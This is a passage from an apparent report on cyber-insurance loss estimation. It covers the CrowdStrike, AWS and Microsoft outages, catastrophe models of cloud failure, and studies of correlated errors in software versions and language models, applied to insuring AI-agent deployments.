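Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the most widely quoted figure, which covers the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which monitors the service status of about 6,000 technology businesses, judged that about 125 of the 500 companies had been disrupted and estimated their losses with its own financial model. The biggest losses were in health care ($1.94 billion), banking ($1.15 billion) and airlines ($0.86 billion). The average loss was $44 million per affected company, or about $11 million per company across the whole group. The total excludes smaller companies, foreign companies and knock-on losses at businesses that depend on the Fortune 500, so the worldwide cost was presumably higher.

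Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* estimates that insurers would pay 10 to 20 percent of the total loss, a ratio it takes from past studies. This is a reasonable first guess, but it isn't based on claims from this outage.

CyberCube, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, estimated losses under standalone cyber policies worldwide. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, made a similar estimate. *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reports an estimate by the cyber insurer Coalition that covers only American policyholders. Cappelletti quotes a much higher preliminary figure from the credit rating agency Fitch.

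| Source | Insured losses covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft | $0.54–1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Standalone cyber policies worldwide | $0.4–1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Cyber insurance worldwide | $0.3–1 billion |
| Coalition, in Day | American cyber policyholders | At most $0.96 billion, perhaps under $0.3 billion |
| Fitch, in Cappelletti | All insured losses worldwide | About $5–9 billion |

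All these firms have commercial interests in the subject. Parametrix sells insurance against technology outages, so a large uninsured loss helps it promote its cover. (Its own cover did not pay out for this outage because it applied to failures of cloud providers, and CrowdStrike is a security company.) CyberCube said that 30 of the 40 largest American and European cyber insurers used its portfolio model, so it benefits if that model looks sensible. Four of the five estimates agree, which is somewhat reassuring, although they relied on much the same early news and similar assumptions about policy terms.

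CyberCube estimated insurers' losses at roughly 3 to 10 percent of the $15 billion that customers pay for cyber insurance each year. It thought the outage might be the largest single loss in the history of "affirmative" cyber insurance, which explicitly covers cyber losses. In its model, insurers should expect a loss this large every two to six years, and the 1-in-200-year loss can reach 234 percent of annual premiums, or about $35 billion. Hampden compares the outage with NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware from 2017 that caused estimated insured losses of more than $3 billion across all types of policy.

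The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that a shared fault can reach many insured companies in one morning, but it is weak evidence of how bad the worst years could be. Its losses were those of an ordinary bad year, so an insurer that based its capital on them could hold too little for an extreme one.

### What claims and lawsuits later showed

A year later, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect on insurers had been negligible, though they also called the outage a "close call" (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). Beazley, a large cyber insurer, had kept its profit guidance despite a potential loss of $80 million to $120 million, according to PYMNTS's *Cyber Insurers Escape Impact of CrowdStrike Outage*. These accounts fit the lower loss estimates much better than they fit Fitch's.

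United Airlines' claim became public because of a dispute with one of its insurers. The airline cancelled more than 1,600 flights, about 12 percent of its schedule, and put its covered loss at $113.7 million. Its insurance provided up to $200 million above a retention of $50 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United says seven insurers paid their full limits and an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million.

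If every insurer paid, United would recover about $64 million, or 56 percent of its loss. This is far above the 10 to 20 percent that Parametrix assumed for large companies, probably because United had bought an unusually high limit. That one claim would make up 6 to 12 percent of the insured loss that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500.

Much of the dispute concerns $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels and other compensation for stranded passengers. United says the law required these payments. According to ch-aviation, Homesite calls them operational choices. Homesite also argues that United counted money recovered from third parties twice and overstated the revenue it lost on flights that operated as scheduled. Mediation failed in April 2026, and both companies then asked a federal court in Chicago to decide. So even when everyone agrees on the cause and date of an outage,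 the size of an insured loss can remain uncertain for years. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling on cover for a computer failure at Southwest Airlines in July 2016.

Companies can also try to recover their losses from the supplier. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its loss at more than $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. ch-aviation reports that in May 2025 the judge allowed several of Delta's claims to proceed and rejected others. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes CrowdStrike's lawyer, who expects the contract to cap any remaining liability in the single-digit millions, which is less than 2 percent of what Delta says it lost.

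The Delta case had not reached trial by March 2026, when *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report, described the exchange of evidence as ongoing. By then, a court had dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit for good, and the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers was on appeal. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses connected with the outage over two financial years, after deducting expected insurance payments. The Delta case matters to insurers because an insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. If contractual caps on liability hold up in court, customers and their insurers bear most of the cost of a shared fault.

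### Why insurance paid only a small part

Many cyber policies cover lost income only after an attack. CrowdStrike caused the outage by accident, so customers could claim for lost income only if their policy also covered "system failure". According to a broker whom Dyson (2024) interviewed for S&P Global, most buyers had some cover of this sort, and insurers had included it as a "throw-in" without charging much more for it. This cover exposed insurers to accumulation risk, and the same broker doubted whether their models of simultaneous losses had included human error as a cause.

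Companies with the right cover could claim only if their outage lasted longer than the policy's waiting period. Guy Carpenter put the typical period at 4 to 12 hours, and many companies had their computers working again before it ended. Retentions and limits then reduced the remaining claims. Parametrix notes that large companies tend to have high retentions and low limits compared with what an outage can cost them, whereas smaller companies often have more cover for lost income than they need.

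An accident is also cheaper to clean up than an attack. According to Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike outage*, insurers did not have to pay for forensic investigators or data restoration, as they often do after an attack. Once a technician had deleted the file, the computer generally worked as before with its data intact.

A more recent outage suggests that waiting periods explain only part of the low payout. Between 12 and 14 November 2026, a fault during a network upgrade disrupted Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software. The severe phase lasted about 18 hours, longer than most waiting periods. Even so, CyberCube expected insured losses of less than $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). It reasoned that most businesses can take orders and payments without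 email, and that staff had other ways to communicate. Other estimates were higher, up to $700 million from the broker Acrisure.

The same distinction should apply to AI agents. A company whose agent takes bookings or approves payments will start losing revenue much sooner in an outage than one whose agent drafts reports, where a day without it is mostly an inconvenience. Even if both companies use the same model from the same provider, the same outage can leave only the first with a claim.

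### Why airlines suffered most

The six airlines in the Fortune 500 accounted for about 1 percent of the group's revenue but 16 percent of its estimated loss, an average of $143 million each. Manufacturing had the largest revenue of any sector, but its 130 companies lost only $36 million in total. About three-quarters of the health care and banking companies suffered direct costs, compared with 43 percent of retailers and wholesalers.

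Part of the difference comes from the technology each industry uses. A company had to use both Windows and CrowdStrike to be directly at risk, and software companies mostly run their cloud servers on Linux. On the day of the outage, about 700 of the technology businesses that Parametrix monitors reported a service interruption, compared with about 300 on a normal working day. Some earlier outages led to more than 1,000 such reports. Industries that rely on physical computers in many locations also recovered more slowly, because someone often had to visit each machine.

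Losses also depended on how quickly each business lost money when its computers stopped. A factory can often make up a lost morning later in the week, but an airline can't sell yesterday's seats. A cancelled flight also leaves its aircraft and crew in the wrong city, which delays other flights after the computers are working again. Delta was still cancelling flights five days later. It cancelled 7,000 flights, more than four times as many as United, although both airlines had received the same file, so the quality of each company's recovery mattered too.

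A list of CrowdStrike's customers would have been a poor predictor of this pattern. In the first days, Dyson reports, CyberCube named manufacturing and IT among the American industries whose large companies were most likely to be exposed, but they were two of the least affected sectors in Parametrix's analysis. To estimate its exposure to a foundation model, an insurer would similarly need to know what each customer's agents do and how long the customer can manage without them.

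Parametrix recommends that insurers spread their policies across industries that rely on different suppliers. This approach would have worked in the CrowdStrike outage, but it will probably work less well for AI agents, since a few companies supply foundation models to nearly every industry. Parametrix also warns against using this one event to model cloud failures, because its analyses of cloud outages show much less exposure in health care.

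### Comparison with a faulty model update

After the outage, CrowdStrike added a check that the number of fields in a rule matches the number the sensor supplies, and another that stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list. It now tests each new rule individually, including with specific values in every field. It also releases rules in stages, starting with a small "canary" group of machines and checking the results before moving to a larger group. Customers can choose when and where they receive rule files. CrowdStrike was already taking most of these precautions with new versions of the sensor before the outage.

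A developer of foundation models could take similar precautions, but they would catch some faults much better than others.

A bad update to a hosted AI model could reach customers faster than CrowdStrike's did. CrowdStrike had to send its file to each computer, and machines that were switched off were unaffected. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so when the provider replaces it, every customer's next request can go to the new version. Providers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which should delay their exposure to a bad update. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar option for the sensor, but it did not apply to rule files. Similarly, a customer on a fixed model version may still receive changes to the provider's safety filters or to the software that runs the model.

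The two kinds of fault also differ in how many customers they harm. Companies' own security settings gave them almost no protection against the CrowdStrike file, because it crashed the operating system those settings ran on. Yet Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 60 percent of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, and Parametrix found disruption at only 25 percent of the Fortune 500, so more than half of those customers seem to have avoided serious trouble. With AI agents, the permissions that deployers set should keep the share of companies harmed smaller when a model makes bad decisions, but not when it goes offline.

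Staged release would almost certainly have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. Delta argues in its lawsuit that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault, and this seems right, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. A bad decision by an AI agent is much harder to detect. The agent may send a payment to the wrong supplier and record it as complete, and nobody will know until the right supplier complains.

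The earlier example of an insurer with a thousand customers shows what this does to a canary test. The customers' agents perform two billion actions a year, and a faulty update raises the rate of losses from one action in 200,000 to one in 20,000. Suppose the provider first releases the update to 1 percent of these customers. Their agents perform about 55,000 actions a day, so this group would suffer five or six losses in two days, compared with the normal rate of about one every four days. That is a clear warning if the customers notice their losses immediately. If they find errors only when they check their accounts at the end of the month, the provider will see nothing unusual and release the update to everyone.

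The cost then depends mostly on how long detection takes. If the provider withdrew the update 78 minutes after full release, as CrowdStrike did, the thousand customers would suffer about 15 losses, worth roughly $120,000 at $8,000 each. If it took 30 days, they would suffer about 8,200 losses, worth $66 million, compared with $6.6 million in a normal month. But that would average only $66,000 per customer, which many would bear within their own retentions.

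A hosted model is easier to roll back because the provider can switch its servers to the previous version without anyone visiting customers' offices with a recovery key. CrowdStrike's repair took so long because the fault disabled the computers that needed to download the correction. The closer AI equivalent is a model that companies have downloaded and run on their own machines, because its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it for them.

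Reversing a faulty model update would not undo what agents did while it was in use. They may have sent money, deleted records or added faulty code to products. Each company would have to find these errors among thousands of correct actions, and some would be irreversible. This work resembles the forensic investigation and data restoration that insurers did not have to pay for in July 2024, so a faulty model update could cost more per affected company than the CrowdStrike outage did, even if the provider corrected it just as fast.

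## Modelled catastrophes: cloud outages and widespread software failure

The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers about as much as an ordinary bad year. To estimate the cost of an extreme year, insurers use catastrophe models, which they first applied to natural disasters. A hurricane model simulates thousands of storms over a map of insured buildings. A cyber model simulates the failure of shared suppliers, using a map of which companies depend on each one.

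### How the models work

A typical cyber catastrophe model needs:

- a list of single points of failure, such as cloud providers and payment processors
- a map of which policyholders depend on each of them
- a probability and a duration for each failure
- the income that each policyholder loses per hour or per day without the service
- the terms of each policy, including whether it covers this kind of failure at all, its waiting period and its limit

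The modeller then simulates many years and adds up the insurer's losses in each. In 10,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200-year loss is roughly the 50th-largest annual total. This method is close to the Marshall-Olkin model, with each supplier's failure as one type of shock.

*Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, shows how much estimation goes into these steps. It covers 12.4 million American businesses. For some of them, outside evidence such as internet address records and job advertisements reveals which cloud provider they use. For the rest, the model assigns providers at random according to market share. It then calculates what a day without the cloud costs each company:

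cost per day = daily revenue × share of revenue that depends on the internet × gross profit ratio

A company with daily revenue of $1 million, half of it online, and a gross profit ratio of 40 percent would lose $200,000 a day during an outage. The online share comes from American census figures on electronic orders, which make up 60.9 percent of manufacturers' shipments but only 6.4 percent of retail sales. Manufacturers lose nothing in the first 12 hours because they usually have stock to sell.

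The model assumes that a working backup reduces a company's daily losses by about 40 percent, and that half of smaller companies and 80 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion get one working within a week. After the provider restores service, a company needs between one and seven more days to return to normal. In an example from the report, a company loses $1 a day, starts its backup after two days, regains cloud service after five and recovers over one further day. It loses $2 before the backup starts, $1.80 while using it and $0.30 during recovery, or $4.10 in total.

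### Why insured losses jump with duration

In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 2,000 policyholders that depend on the same cloud provider. Each loses $50,000 per hour of an outage, and each policy has an eight-hour waiting period. If an outage lasts D hours, where D is more than eight, each policy pays $50,000 × (D − 8), up to its limit.

| Length of outage | Economic loss | Insured loss without a limit | Insured loss with a $500,000 limit per policy |
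|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $0.6 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 9 hours | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 18 hours | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 24 hours | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $1 billion |
| 72 hours | $7.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $1 billion |

The economic loss is the total that businesses lose, and the insured loss is the part insurers pay. A six-hour outage costs the policyholders $600 million and the insurer nothing. In a 24-hour outage, each policy pays for the 16 hours after the waiting period, or $800,000 per company and $1.6 billion in total. Doubling an outage from nine hours to 18 doubles the economic loss but increases the insured loss tenfold. In longer outages, the policy limit affects the insured loss more than the waiting period does.

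An insurer therefore learns little about long outages from its claims for short ones. On 30 July 2024, several services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, ran slowly or returned errors from 2:45 PM to 9:37 PM, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*. Ten outages of that length would produce no claims in the example. On policies without a limit, the insurer should expect to pay $16 million a year if a 24-hour outage has a 1 percent annual chance, and $32 million if the chance is 2 percent. As with the shared faults in cases B and C, the insurer could hardly determine from its own records which price was right.

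In practice, a waiting period doesn't exclude every outage shorter than itself, because companies don't all recover when the provider does. *Cloud Down* estimates that an outage of half a day to one day at the largest provider would cost insurers $1.08 billion with an eight-hour waiting period. With a 24-hour waiting period, the cost would still be $0.68 billion, because most companies need more than a day to return to normal after service resumes. For an outage of 5.5 to 11 days, the longer waiting period reduces the insured loss by only 8 percent. Insurers therefore need coverage limits to protect themselves against outages that last for days, although waiting periods work well for those that last for hours.

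### The scenarios from Lloyd's

*Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017), a report by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence, describes the best-known cloud scenario. An environmental activist contributes code to a hypervisor, the software that lets one physical server run many customers' virtual machines. The code contains a hidden instruction to crash on a certain date. Cloud providers install it over the following year, and on that date their servers crash and cannot restart. Engineers need 24 hours to find the cause and another 24 to write a fix. The best-prepared customers recover after 55 hours, and the least prepared after almost six days.

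A second scenario in the same report begins when an analyst leaves a bag on a train. The bag contains a paper describing a flaw in an operating system with 45 percent of the world market. Criminals buy the paper and use the flaw to attack companies.

| Scenario | Length of outage | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard, cloud, large loss | 12–18 hours | $4.6 billion | $0.62 billion |
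| Maynard, cloud, extreme loss | 2.5–3 days | $53 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Maynard, software flaw, large loss | – | $9.7 billion | $0.76 billion |
| Maynard, software flaw, extreme loss | – | $28.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| *Cloud Down*, largest provider | 0.5–1 day | $5.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| *Cloud Down*, largest provider | 3–6 days | $14.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| *Cloud Down*, largest provider | 5.5–11 days | $23.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

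Insurers pay less than a fifth of the economic loss in every row, mostly because few companies had cyber insurance. Maynard assumes that between 2 and 15 percent had it, with limits of 1 to 3 percent of annual revenue. When an outside supplier failed, policies paid only part of that limit, from 20 percent for small companies to 50 percent for large ones. Cyber insurance has grown a great deal since then, so the same outage would now cost insurers more, even if the economic loss were no greater. Neither report counts silent cover, which is cover for losses that a policy neither names nor excludes. Suppliers bear very little of the loss. *Cloud Down* notes that the major cloud providers compensate customers with credits for future use, based on the customer's fees rather than its losses.

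The central estimates are very uncertain. Maynard's 95 percent range for the extreme cloud loss runs from $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion. The two reports also differ on how losses grow with the length of an outage. Maynard's extreme outage lasts four to five times as long as the large one but causes more than 11 times the economic loss, so it must also reach more companies or cost each of them more per hour. In *Cloud Down*, an outage about six times as long costs only 2.5 times as much, partly because companies start using their backups and partly because even a short outage takes days to recover from.

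Lloyd's has also published a much larger figure, $3.5 trillion, for an attack on a major payments system. The attack would start with malicious code in software that financial firms use to confirm transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Lloyd's of London*. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled three severities, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, and $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of those losses. This figure measures lost economic output over five years and gives almost no indication of what insurers would pay. The whole cyber insurance market collected just over $9 billion in premiums in 2022.

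Readers can easily misunderstand the probabilities too. Actuarial Review, a magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, describes the $3.5 trillion loss as a 1-in-30-year event, but Lloyd's gives that frequency to the mildest version, which costs $2.2 trillion. The most extreme version is a 1-in-1,000-year event. (Lloyd's also presents the figures as chances over the next five years. A chance of 3.32 percent matches a 1-in-30-year event only if it is an annual chance.)

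An estimate of the whole insurance market's loss at a stated return period is more useful for setting insurers' capital. CyberCube's 2024 estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss is up to 234 percent of annual premiums. Maynard's extreme cloud loss equals about 250 percent of 2017 premiums. These percentages are close, but they only weakly confirm each other because CyberCube's covers a bad year, Maynard's covers a single event, and the two share no stated return period.

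### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and one of the most heavily used is in Northern Virginia. On the night of 19 October 2025, part of that region failed, and AWS took about 14 and a half hours to restore normal service. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Coinbase, among other services.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to an error in the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS runs three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses, so that one can fail without harm. That night, one copy was applying an old update unusually slowly. A second copy finished a newer update and began to delete outdated ones. The slow copy then replaced the new addresses with its old ones, and the second copy deleted those as outdated.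 This left DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to correct the record by hand.

Customers could reach DynamoDB again in less than three hours, but a second failure followed. While the database was unavailable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registration of many of them. It then tried to register them all at once, but the requests expired before it could finish. Customers had trouble starting new servers until early the next afternoon. *Cloud Down* describes a similar sequence in an AWS outage of April 2011, when storage machines regained their network connection and all began looking for space to copy their data, using up the available capacity. In both cases, repairing one fault caused thousands of machines to do the same thing at once.

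A catastrophe model that gives this event a single duration would misjudge many claims. A company that needed only DynamoDB was without it for under three hours, well within an eight-hour waiting period. One that had to start new servers could have had trouble for 14 hours. Servers already running kept working throughout. Parametrix measured a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes and a second, more fragmented phase of 7.5 hours, both shorter than eight hours, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025).

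Parametrix estimated that the AWS outage cost American companies $500 million to $650 million. A week earlier it had told Artemis, a news service for catastrophe investors, that the worldwide cost might run to billions, though the event was too small to count as a catastrophe. CyberCube's preliminary estimate of the worldwide insured loss was $38 million to $581 million, with the lower end much more likely. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) gives about $40 million as the probable figure. CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports that CyberCube believed the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organisations and perhaps 70,000 in all. If 70,000 were affected, an insured loss of $40 million would average less than $600 per organisation.

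These losses are far below those in the comparable scenario in *Cloud Down*, where an outage of half a day to one day at the largest provider costs American businesses $5.9 billion and insurers $1.1 billion. This is probably mainly because every service fails in every region in the scenario, whereas AWS lost some services in one region. The AWS outage suggests that a provider can have a serious outage that falls far short of total failure, but it does not show that the model overstates the cost of a total failure.

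Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites and applications. Microsoft had controls that should have caught the mistake, but a software bug disabled them. Actuarial Review says insurers call such events "kitty cats", meaning small catastrophes, and warns that several in one year could add up.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

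The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 lasted longer than the AWS outage and reached companies in almost every industry. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, reports that the cause was a faulty fix for Microsoft's network gateway servers, more than 80 percent of which were not responding at the worst point. It was the longest of four outages in 2026 of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Another, in August, lasted 15.4 hours.

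Measurements of the November outage's length differ. CyberCube counted about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, while Microsoft's preliminary report gave 23 hours and 50 minutes. After an eight-hour waiting period, a policy might pay for 10, 30 or about 16 hours, respectively. All three measures are reasonable, but the choice between them can change the insured loss by a factor of three, even if the estimate of customers' lost income per hour stays the same.

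The loss estimates differ by more than that. CyberCube's figure of less than $100 million was among the lowest, and the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected $300 million to $500 million. Hinton attributes the $700 million estimate to the modelling firm Kovrr and gives its range as $300 million to $1.4 billion, but Insurance Journal attributes the estimate to the broker Acrisure. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports that the investment manager Euler ILS estimated between $100 million and $1 billion. Even the top of that range was well below the level at which investors in cyber catastrophe bonds would start to pay for insurers' losses.

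Nir Perry, the head of Cyberwrite, which sells cyber risk analysis to insurers, thinks most of the disagreement is about the share of customers who lost service. Cyberwrite scanned 50,000 random companies and found that 50.1 percent used Exchange Online, ranging from 31 percent in Spain to 71 percent in Australia. It then modelled a deliberately severe case in which each of those customers loses all its income for 24 hours. The economic loss was $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion, and the insured loss was $740 million to $850 million. Cyberwrite calls this an upper bound, but it covers only the companies in the sample, so it cannot be an upper bound for the whole market.

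Companies with at least $1 billion in revenue made up 4 percent of the affected group but accounted for more than 70 percent of the modelled loss. To improve its estimate, an insurer should therefore start by finding out what its largest customers do when email stops. Perry's examples of companies that would lose money quickly include freight brokers that take same-day bookings by email and wholesalers that take orders by email.

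### Where the models are weakest

Modellers have very few severe outages to learn from. *Cloud Down* draws on a record of 74 outages at four cloud providers between 2009 and 2015. Twelve lasted at least half a day, five lasted at least a day and a half, and none lasted more than five days. The report's longest scenario, 5.5 to 11 days, is longer than any outage in this record.

Extrapolating from the record gives very different results depending on the curve used. If the chance that an outage continues falls by the same proportion every hour (an exponential curve), the counts of twelve and five imply an outage of more than five days about once in 30 years. If the chance falls by the same proportion each time the duration doubles (a Pareto curve), they imply one about every four years. Seven years without such an outage would not be very surprising under either curve. Switching curves could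 change an insurer's expected loss from long outages by a factor of about eight.

Only two of the 74 outages reached every region of a provider, as the scenarios assume. Both were at Microsoft in 2013, and neither lasted more than half a day. One happened because Microsoft let security certificates expire. The other came from an update to a component that could run in only one version across the whole cloud, so engineers could not try it in a few data centres first. Long failures of a whole provider have no precedent, so the report also relies on assumptions about recovery. It assumes that no company regains service in the first half of the period and that companies then return at a steady rate. It also sets the correlation between companies' recovery times at 0.49, which matters because the outcome is much worse if everyone recovers late in the same event.

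Models from different firms distribute the losses differently across industries. Financial companies bear about 32 percent of the economic loss in Maynard's extreme cloud scenario but only 3 percent in a three-to-six-day outage in *Cloud Down*, where manufacturers bear 58 percent. *Cloud Down* gets this result by using electronic orders to measure dependence on the cloud. But a factory may receive most of its orders electronically without needing a public cloud provider, and manufacturers had small losses in the CrowdStrike outage. Insurers find it hard to check such choices because most analysis of accidental outages is in the event catalogues of a few modelling firms. If many insurers use the same catalogue, they will underestimate the same events.

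The map of dependencies also has gaps, because a company's suppliers are not always known. Market share is a fairly good substitute when estimating losses for the whole country. *Cloud Down* found that using it instead of known suppliers changed estimated insured losses by 7 to 10 percent on average. For one insurer's portfolio, the average difference was about 24 percent. In one case, market share gave a loss of $177 million, while the more detailed method gave $124 million. In the report's random groups of 100 companies, the number of customers of Dyn, a provider of internet address services with about 4 percent of the market, ranged from zero to nine.

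A company can also depend on a provider without buying anything from it. During the AWS outage, some customers elsewhere in the world could not sign in because sign-in relied on Northern Virginia. For the same reason, customers of one AWS database lost a way of running queries in every region. A list that placed these companies in Frankfurt or Tokyo would have classed them as safe. Security products can also hide a supplier from an outside scan. Cyberwrite found 2,867 companies whose email passed through one of two filtering services, and confirmed that at least 56 percent of them used Exchange Online behind the filter.

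### What carries over to AI agents

An outage at an AI provider fits these models quite well. Modellers can add the provider to the list of single points of failure and keep the rest of the calculation in the same form. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so there would be few to add. They also say that the industry has yet to develop formal catastrophe scenarios for AI.

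AI outages would overlap with cloud outages, and an insurer that modelled them as independent events would understate the worst years. *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally* (Owens, 2026) reports that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 also cut users off from Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The AWS outage would have disrupted an agent that starts a new server for each task more than one on a server that was already running, even if both used the same model and the model was working. CyberCube has warned that companies are concentrating their AI on a few providers of computing, cloud services and foundation models, and that the ability to recover may come to matter more for interruption losses than prevention (Insurance Times, 2026).

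The assumptions about backups would need new numbers for AI agents. *Cloud Down* assumes that 27 percent of smaller companies and 44 percent of those with revenue over $1 billion would have a backup working within a day. Switching an agent to another provider's model may take minutes if the company has prepared for it. Otherwise, staff may have to do the work by hand, which gets harder as companies give more work to agents and employ fewer people who know how to do it.

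The models are much less useful when an agent keeps running but does the wrong thing. Nobody loses access to a service, so there is no outage to measure and no waiting period begins. The cost depends on the number and size of the errors. In the example with 2,000 policyholders, a six-hour outage cost the insurer nothing. If the provider's model instead made bad payment decisions for six hours, and one company in twenty lost $1 million, the losses would total $100 million. Only retentions and limits would reduce the insurer's share, if the policies cover such losses.

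Backups don't help in this case until somebody notices the errors. The software-flaw scenario in *Counting the cost* is a closer comparison than the cloud scenario, because the flawed system keeps working and only some of its users suffer a loss. But in that scenario, criminals choose the victims. With a faulty AI model, the number of victims depends on how many deployments make the same mistake on similar tasks, and outage records contain no information about that.

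## Experiments: how often AI models fail on the same tasks

Experiments can suggest how many AI deployments would make the same mistake. Researchers give several systems the same tasks and count how often they fail on the same one. Software engineers began doing this in the 1980s, when designers of aircraft and railway signals were already relying on a formula that assumed that failures were independent.

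### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The formula came from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new test cases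 and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right 99 percent of the time. At these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same test case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two test cases eight programs failed. About a fifth of all individual failures coincided with another program's failure.

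Shared teachers don't explain this, because the common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. There are two cases, and more than one student forgot the same one. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes.

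They were careful not to claim too much from one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of work experience. They concluded that extra versions may still help, but less than the formula predicts. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with multiple versions again because AI has made code cheap to write. If one AI model writes every version, the versions will probably share even more faults than the students' programs did.

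### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written independently can fail together. Consider all the programs that people might write for a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arrive in use:

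chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 2 percent of inputs are hard, that half of all possible programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000. Instead they fail together on one in 200 (2 percent times a half times a half), fifty times as often. The mathematics is the same as for shared rate uncertainty, with the difficulty of the input in place of the unknown failure rate.

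Adding versions can make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programs fail on a hard input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails on it about 65 percent of the time.

In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) describe a later version of the theory in which the teams must use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. They also warn that some kinds of testing, such as checking two versions against each other, make each version more reliable but the pair more alike. Something similar may happen when AI developers all tune their models to do well on the same public benchmarks.

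### Mistakes that AI models have in common

Researchers have borrowed the word "monoculture" from the debate about operating systems and applied it to decision-making algorithms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early work, most of which concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued that employers can end up with worse staff if they all screen applicants with the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied whether systems built from the same components produce the same outcomes, which could lead every employer to reject the same person.

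Kim and colleagues then measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They used the models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one called Helm, run by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
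|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An insurer that counted these as separate models because they have different names and owners would probably have overestimated its diversification.

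More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so a raw count of agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure corrects for this:

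similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

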